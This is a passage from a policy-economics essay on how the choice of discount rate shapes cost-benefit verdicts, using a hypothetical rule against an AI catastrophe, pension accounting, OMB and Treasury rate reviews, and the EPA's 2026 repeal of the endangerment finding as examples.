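Advocates of a rule can exaggerate its benefit as easily as opponents can hide it, most simply by discounting costs at a higher rate than benefits. Discounting the costs at 7% and the benefits at 2% gives the rule against the year 25 disaster a gain of $26 billion. Using 2% for both gives a gain of $16 billion, and using 7% for both gives a loss of $17 billion.

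It also changes which rules pass. A weaker rule that cut the risk by only 0.3 points would pass the mixed test but fail at 7%, 3%, 2% and 1.5%.

Doing this understates the rule's cost. The argument for it is that companies would pay for the rule with money they could have invested at 7%, while the public would receive a benefit unrelated to company profits. But losing that investment raises the true cost, and discounting at 7% lowers the estimate. If all of the cost fell on investment, OMB's shadow price of $1.20 per dollar of lost investment would raise it from $45 billion to $54 billion at a 2% discount rate, and cut the gain to $7 billion.

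Moore and Vining (2018) think this adjustment is generally unnecessary because most government measures mainly affect consumption. A rule on AI companies could be an exception, since they might otherwise have spent the money on data centres.

Using two rates also makes delay look attractive, which was Sunstein and Rowell's objection to a zero rate. If the government postponed the whole programme by ten years, so that it protected people from a disaster in year 35 instead, the apparent gain would rise from $26 billion to $32 billion because discounting would shrink the costs faster than the benefits. According to *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, leaving benefits undiscounted always makes delay look better unless the ability to produce them fades quickly.

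Viscusi sensibly concludes that, for policies affecting later generations, an agency should count distant benefits and costs in full and then discount them at the same rate. Using different rates for different items is justified only when the items carry different risks, and this exception makes two more errors possible.

### Adjusting for risk twice

An unjustified premium for risk can hide the value of preventing a disaster. The same adjustment, made twice in the other direction, inflates it.

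If the $20 trillion is all lost consumption and takes 40% of a year's spending from the countries it hits, preventing each dollar of expected loss is worth about $1.34, as in the British examples. An analyst can either multiply the benefit by 1.34 and discount at the risk-free 2%, or leave the benefit unchanged and discount at 1.5%, which already includes a reduction for the same reason. Multiplying by 1.34 and also discounting at 1.5% would count the victims' poverty twice.

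Here is how that affects a weaker rule that cuts the risk of the year-25 disaster by 0.25 percentage points and costs $45 billion, discounted at 2%.

| Treatment of risk | Benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None, discounted at 2% | $30 billion | Fails |
| Lower rate of 1.5% | $34 billion | Fails |
| Benefit multiplied by 1.34, discounted at 2% | $41 billion | Fails |
| Both | $46 billion | Passes |

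Each adjustment is legitimate and neither one is enough to save the rule. Together they get it through.

Moore and Vining, like OMB, want analysts to adjust the benefit and then discount it at the risk-free rate. They add that the adjustment is usually too small to matter, which is true of most regulations. But for a disaster 25 years away that cuts consumption by 40%, the adjustment has about the same effect as lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2%.

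### Discounting the lost benefits of AI too heavily

So far the only cost counted for the rule has been compliance, and its critics would say this omits the main cost. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar John McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk partly because regulation would impede extraordinary benefits. OMB's 2023 circular also recognised this kind of cost, mentioning approval processes that slow innovation.

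If the rule prevents the disaster in year 5, it yields a gain of $46 billion at a 2% discount rate. But the rule also delays AI research, so people lose $120 billion of expected benefits in year 30, perhaps from cheaper medicines. Whether the rule is worth adopting then depends on how the analyst discounts that loss.

| Rate applied to the lost AI benefits | Their present value | Net result of the rule |
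|---|---|---|
| 7% | $16 billion | +$30 billion |
| 3% | $49 billion | −$4 billion |
| 2% | $66 billion | −$21 billion |

The $120 billion is an expected value, so it already accounts for the chance that the medicines never appear. The uncertainty of benefits in 2056 therefore gives an advocate of the rule no reason to prefer the first row.

Some premium is fair, because AI's gains would probably come in a future where people are already rich. *Accounting for Systematic Risk in Benefit-Cost Analysis* proposes, as a rule of thumb, adding one percentage point for costs or benefits that rise with consumption per person and subtracting one for those that fall. That leads to the middle row, where the safety rule narrowly fails. It would pass at any rate above about 3.3%. A rate of 7% would require a premium of five points, about the extra return investors get for holding shares. If the disaster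 would also strike in a boom, an advocate who accepts that premium for AI's gains would have trouble explaining why the safety benefits deserve none.

### A loss that never ends

In every calculation so far, the world recovers. After a permanent disaster, of which extinction is the extreme case, there is no later year in which things return to normal.

Replace the $20 trillion with a loss of C every year, forever, starting a year after the disaster. Its value when the disaster happens is:

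C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + C/(1 + r)³ + … = C/r

The reason is the same as for an endowment. A fund of C/r that earns r pays out C a year and never runs down. To get the value today, the analyst also discounts for the wait of t years, so the discount rate enters twice:

PV = C / (r × (1 + r)^t)

With C at $1 trillion, the rule's half-point cut in risk is worth $5 billion a year from then on.

| Discount rate | Value of the loss when it begins | Benefit of the rule, disaster in year 5 | Benefit of the rule, disaster in year 25 |
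|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $14 trillion | $51 billion | $13 billion |
| 3% | $33 trillion | $144 billion | $80 billion |
| 2% | $50 trillion | $226 billion | $152 billion |
| 1.5% | $67 trillion | $309 billion | $230 billion |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The costs are the same as before, so the rule still passes at every rate in year 5 and still fails at 7% in year 25. But the margins are far more sensitive to the discount rate. Cutting the rate from 7% to 2% now more than quadruples the benefit for a disaster in year 5, compared with an increase of about a quarter for the one-off loss. For a disaster in year 25, the benefit rises nearly twelvefold, compared with about threefold for the one-off loss.

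Even an early extinction causes most of its losses late, which weakens the otherwise good argument that the discount rate hardly matters to anyone who expects the danger soon. At a rate of 2%, a small change in the rate changes the present value of a permanent loss beginning in year 5 by the same proportion as that of a one-off loss in year 56. At 7%, the equivalent one-off loss falls in only about year 20, because that rate already gives distant losses so little weight.

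For a permanent loss starting in year 25, the rule has to cut the risk by 1.33 percentage points to break even at a 7% discount rate, but by only 0.15 points at 2%. This ninefold difference is larger than the fivefold gap between a 5% and a 25% chance of catastrophe, but much smaller than the gap between the estimates of the most worried forecasters and those of the sceptics.

In the last row of the table, a zero rate again produces an infinite total. The economists Fleurbaey and Zuber discuss the same problem in health policy, where it is called the "eradication paradox." Without discounting, the benefit of trying to wipe out a disease is infinite even if the attempt might fail, so a health ministry should spend its whole budget on eradication and let current patients suffer. They quote a description of the paradox as "the only strong argument for discounting" and a later reply that discounting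 future health is an artificial way out.

The AI rule's benefit becomes finite once the calculation includes a background risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction from other causes is a constant 0.1% a year, the benefit is about $5 trillion with no other discounting. At 0.01% a year, it is about $50 trillion. An official who sets the discount rate to zero to avoid an arbitrary choice therefore has to rely on an even less certain number, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

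## Who gains from a convenient rate, and where the pension comparison fails

A higher discount rate makes both a pension debt and the benefit of preventing a distant AI disaster look smaller. Few people check the choice of rate in either case. The American Action Forum complained in *Discounting Consumers* that discount rates "occupy a relatively hidden space in the regulatory world." Moore and Vining point out that the effect compounds, so the further apart in time a measure's costs and benefits fall, the more easily the rate determines whether it passes.

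A convenient discount rate can let a city report a smaller pension debt and put off raising taxes. It may also let a company avoid paying for AI safety tests by making their benefits look small. But the pension comparison fails in other respects, because an AI disaster is not a debt and the officials who assess AI rules don't usually choose their own rate.

### A debt of known size

The economists' case against discounting pensions at expected returns depends on safe bonds, whose prices show what the promised pensions cost. No bond pays out when AI causes a disaster, so no market price shows what preventing one is worth.

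The pension comparison holds in one respect, which is that the discount rate has to match the risk of what is being valued. For a pension, this means using the yield on safe bonds, but for a disaster it only rules out using a risk premium based on company profits. The right rate could still be above or below 2%, so the pension dispute doesn't prove that AI rules should be evaluated at 2%.

Pension payments are also uncertain. If retired workers live long enough to collect 10% more than the actuaries expected, the liability rises by about 10%. Changing the discount rate can double the liability, so a pension fund can solve much of its problem by correcting the rate. An agency assessing AI risk would still have most of its problem left after correcting its rate, because forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100.

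Pension mistakes also come to light. If a city sets aside too little, taxpayers have to make up the shortfall when payments fall due. But an official who undervalues prevention may never learn of the mistake. If an agency treats a 10% chance of disaster as negligible, nine times out of ten nothing happens and the agency seems to have been right. An official who exaggerates the danger is just as unlikely to be proved wrong, because supporters of the resulting rule can credit it with preventing the disaster.

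### People who can object

A retired clerk can go to court to enforce a pension contract, but many victims of an AI disaster would have had no such chance to object, because they live abroad or have not yet been born.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the clerk usually gets her pension whatever rate the city uses. A high rate hurts later taxpayers, some of whom are also unborn. Workers can even gain from a high rate, as they did in the 1990s when apparent surpluses led plans to raise benefits. Future taxpayers are therefore a closer match for future victims than the clerk is, though taxpayers can recover from an inherited shortfall, unlike people killed in a disaster.

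If the disaster could come in year 5, nearly all of its victims are alive now and have reason to complain. The lack of anyone to complain is mainly a problem for later disasters, where the discount rate matters most.

### Trustees and central offices

American pension trustees could justify a higher rate by buying riskier assets. A regulator can't do the equivalent, because OMB sets the rates for every agency. Viscusi, in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, found that agencies' discounting had become more consistent, but he thought OMB had still left a gap by letting agencies use lower rates for later generations without a clear limit.

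Because the White House sets the discount rate for all agencies, an agency tempted to improve its result has to adjust other assumptions instead. The White House can change the rate, but it has to do so publicly and can't tailor it to one rule.

Pension and regulatory rates also differ in who pays when the rate is lowered. A city that lowers its pension rate needs more money in its next budget, so boards resist. When a government lowers its regulatory rate, it pays little, because companies and their customers pay for any extra rules. One would therefore expect pension rates to stay too high, and regulatory rates to move in either direction depending on the government's aims.

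American regulatory discount rates hardly changed for thirty years. The 7% rate dates from 1992, and the Clinton and Obama administrations kept it even though a lower rate would have helped many of the rules they issued. Fraas and Morgenstern (2014), in *Identifying the Analytical Implications of Alternative Regulatory Philosophies*, found only modest differences between administrations from 1997 to 2012. They lean towards thinking that both parties had accepted the basic method and that OIRA's career staff enforced it.

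Then the rate changed twice in two years, each time in the direction that suited the sitting president's policy. The timing is consistent with a political motive but doesn't prove one, because OMB had evidence for its cut to 2% and the 2025 order restored a rate that both parties had used.

Outside groups mostly took the sides one would expect, but their interests are a poor guide to the quality of their arguments. The Economic Policy Institute, which is close to the labour movement, called the new advice on discounting an improvement. *Comment on Proposed OMB Circular A-4* (2023), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, warned that a 1.7% rate could overstate benefits and grossly underestimate costs. But a lower rate does not itself cause costs to be underestimated, because it makes future costs look larger too. CEI, though also a free-market group, agreed that OMB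 was right to stop recommending 7%, but wanted a different interest rate to account for lost investment.

### A repeal that fails at 3% and passes at 7%

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with every vehicle standard based on it. Buyers would pay less for vehicles and more for fuel. The EPA's impact analysis, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), gives the net result for 2027 to 2055 under four sets of assumptions, none of which puts a price on climate damage.

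| Fuel price | Fuel costs counted | Net result at 3% | Net result at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | All | −$180 billion | +$89 billion |
| Low oil price | All | +$250 billion | +$320 billion |
| Official forecast | First 2.5 years | +$790 billion | +$600 billion |
| Low oil price | First 2.5 years | +$920 billion | +$680 billion |

Under the first set of assumptions, the discount rate determines whether the repeal shows a net gain or a net loss, because buyers save on vehicles before they pay most of the extra fuel costs. By 2055 the repeal has a net cost of $120 billion a year. A steady decline from a gain of about $70 billion in 2027 to that loss would fit both totals. On that path, the annual gains become losses in the late 2030s, and the repeal breaks even overall at a discount rate of about 5%.

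Other assumptions matter more than the rate. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% improves the first result by $269 billion. At 3%, assuming the low oil price improves it by $430 billion, and ignoring fuel costs after 2.5 years improves it by $970 billion. The end date also has a large effect. If the yearly loss stayed at $120 billion for ten more years, the repeal would fail the cost-benefit test even at 7%.

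The EPA justifies the 2.5-year limit by saying that buyers seem to ignore later fuel savings, perhaps because efficient vehicles lack other features they want. It presents the two treatments as upper and lower bounds on the true value. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, replies that buyers still receive the savings they overlook. A car that saves $100 a year for eight years is worth about $600 more at a 7% rate. Buyers may pay only $130 more for it, but their fuel bills fall by the full $800. Tsai's argument is stronger, because the research that the EPA relied on had allowed for lost performance and still found that stricter standards left people $83 billion better off. Resources for the Future likewise found that, at a 3% rate, higher fuel costs outweigh the $717 billion consumers would otherwise gain from the repeal.

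EPA advertised savings of more than $1.3 trillion from repealing the endangerment finding. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, did not mention the almost $1.5 trillion of costs, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026). The advertised figure matches the savings before costs at a 3% discount rate. At 7%, those savings are $850 billion. So EPA publicized the figure from the rate that makes the savings look largest, although at that rate the repeal's costs exceed its savings under the official fuel forecast.

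An EPA spokeswoman told the Daily Herald that the analysis had considered different fuel prices and discount rates. It had, and anyone who opened the document could find the loss. The agency also had ordinary reasons to do a new analysis, since Congress had ended tax credits for electric vehicles and demand for them had weakened. But E&E News reported in *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding* that, for the draft, the agency had reused the Biden administration's modelling and changed the assumptions.

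### How often the rate decides

Nobody seems to have counted how often a change of discount rate alone reverses an agency's verdict. The nearest evidence concerns the price of carbon. *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (Loris, Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost per ton of emissions avoided under 26 American climate regulations with two official values for the damage a ton does. Of the 26 regulations, 17 cost more than the climate damage they prevented when a ton was valued at about $64, but only eight did at about $195.

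The higher value therefore changes the result for nine of the 26 regulations. But a lower discount rate explains only part of the increase from $64 to $195, and the comparison leaves out cleaner air and fuel savings. With those included, most had benefits greater than their costs.

In examples chosen by advocates, new assumptions greatly change a rule's estimated benefits but not whether they exceed its costs. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *How Updated Climate Damage Values and Discount Rates Will Affect Regulatory Analysis* reworks three proposed rules with a lower discount rate and higher carbon values, which raises their net benefits by a factor of two to four. The American Action Forum, arguing the other way, chose energy-efficiency standards whose estimated benefits fell from $5.6 billion at 3% to $1.5 billion at 5%. Since both groups picked cases to make a point and neither showed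 a reversal, reversals are probably uncommon for ordinary regulations. An AI rule with costs now and benefits in 25 years is more vulnerable to one than most.

### Complaints about British investment

In Britain, the pressure to change the rate came from people who wanted more long-term investment. HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) records complaints that the old rate "unfairly undermines" large schemes whose benefits come late. *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the Treasury heard these complaints during a wider review of whether projects outside London and the south-east were being appraised fairly.

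The complainants got a lower rate, but their pressure may not have produced it. The Treasury also asked Freeman and Groom whether to return to a social opportunity cost rate, which could have led to a higher one. Slower growth was a separate reason to cut the rate. But the same two economists had worked on a 2018 review, and the rate stayed at 3.5% afterward. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two outcomes came from new evidence and how much from a government that wanted to build more.

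### What each side would want for an AI rule

An AI company that has to pay for tests now would prefer a high rate if the disaster is decades away. If it also argues that the tests would delay medical cures until 2056, it needs a low rate to make that loss look large. Safety advocates would be tempted to use a low rate for the disaster and a high one for the delayed cures.

Companies and advocates have had little reason to fight over the discount rate so far. Officials have left catastrophe out of their analyses, which treats the benefit of preventing it as zero, and that suits a company better than a benefit discounted at 7%. Advocates can also gain more by assuming a larger cut in risk than by pressing for a lower rate.

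Agencies that want a rule can also gain from a low rate. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* complained that the Food and Drug Administration had analysed a proposed rule using only the 2% rate. The agency could answer that OMB had made 2% the default. When OMB proposed in 2023 to let agencies give extra weight to poorer people in their main estimates, Blomquist feared this would push agency economists towards team play at the expense of objectivity. His worry would apply equally to a discount rate that those economists could choose themselves.

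### Showing several rates

Most of the experts who reviewed OMB's draft wanted results at more than one rate. One of them, the law professor Cary Coglianese, saw a case for keeping 3% as one of the rates, so that readers could compare new analyses with old ones. If a rule passes at every plausible rate, people who disagree about discounting can stop arguing about that rule.

The objection to reporting more than one figure is that officials will quote whichever they like, and the EPA's publicity supports this objection. Reporting a single figure, as Freeman and Groom prefer, would at least prevent that. Resources for the Future's *The Shadow Price of Capital* adds that calculations at 7% are generally incorrect and can be extremely misleading for long-lived effects. On that view, a second figure at 7% would generally give readers a wrong result.

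A reader's impression of a rule depends heavily on which discount rates are listed. In a 2018 survey of experts, the median rate was 2%, and 90% were comfortable with a rate between 1% and 3%, according to Iowa State University's *What are the implications of changing the discount rate*. The AI rule aimed at a disaster in year 25 passes throughout that range, with a gain of $31 billion at 1% and $5 billion at 3%. At the official American rates of 3% and 7%, the rule passes at 3% but fails at 7%.

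*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) offers a way to decide without settling on a single discount rate. At each rate in a range, the official works out how much society would lose by choosing each option instead of the best one, then takes the option whose largest loss is smallest. If the right rate lies between 2% and 7%, adopting the AI rule could lose up to $17 billion and rejecting it could lose up to $16 billion, so the official rejects it. If the range starts at 1.5%, rejecting it could lose up to $23 billion, so the official adopts it. Someone still has to choose the range, and a small change at one end can reverse the decision.

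### Fixing the rate in advance

A government can make it harder to choose a convenient rate by setting the rate before anyone knows which rules it will affect. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, uses a formula to set the rate for its water projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, the rate is the average yield on Treasury bonds with at least 15 years left to run, rounded to the nearest eighth of a percentage point. It can't move by more than a quarter of a point a year.

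Setting the rate by formula prevents tinkering but doesn't guarantee that the formula is right. In 2016 the formula gave 3.125%, while most other federal programmes used 7%, so a benefit 25 years away counted for about two and a half times as much if it came from a Corps project. The limit on yearly changes also makes the rate slow to correct, and a fall from 7% to 3.125% would take 16 years.

Britain relies on regular reviews instead. Under the 2025 terms of reference, Freeman and Groom had full control over what they published. Officials from other public bodies could comment on a draft, and the Treasury promised not to use its monthly meetings with the two economists to influence their findings. But the Treasury chose the reviewers, wrote the questions and kept the right to reject the answers. This falls short of full independence, though the public can see if ministers reject published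 advice. The greater temptation under this system lies in deciding whether a particular rule counts as social insurance and gets a lower rate.

The second figure that American actuaries now disclose is a less useful model for regulators. For a pension, the low-risk figure is roughly what it would cost to secure the promise with safe bonds. An AI rule's benefits discounted at 2% have no comparable meaning unless the analyst has already adjusted them for risk. American agencies already report two figures, and the EPA still advertised a number that left out the costs.

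### Yearly effects and break-even figures

Christina Romer, another of OMB's reviewers, called it essential for agencies to publish costs and benefits year by year, so that others could try their own discount rates. The EPA's summary tables for the vehicle repeal show only one individual year, 2055. A full table would have shown readers when the gains turned into losses and that the losses were still large when the analysis ended.

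In a yearly table, the official has to assign the uncertain loss from an AI disaster to a particular year, so an entry of $100 billion in 2051 could look like a forecast. Separate tables for an early and a late disaster would show that the timing is an assumption. Undiscounted totals can also mislead, because an advocate could quote the sum of a century of losses as if they all occurred today.

If the disaster is far in the future, the break-even cut in risk still depends on the discount rate, so an official who publishes only one break-even figure can pick the convenient one.

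An agency could also publish the discount rate at which a rule's benefits equal its costs. The AI rule passes the cost-benefit test below about 3.6% if the disaster comes in year 25, and the EPA's repeal passes above about 5% on the official fuel forecast. Readers can compare either number with the rate they think is right, and officials have no list of results to choose from. It would probably be best for a central office to set the main rate and for agencies to publish the yearly effects, the break-even cut in risk and this break-even rate beside it.
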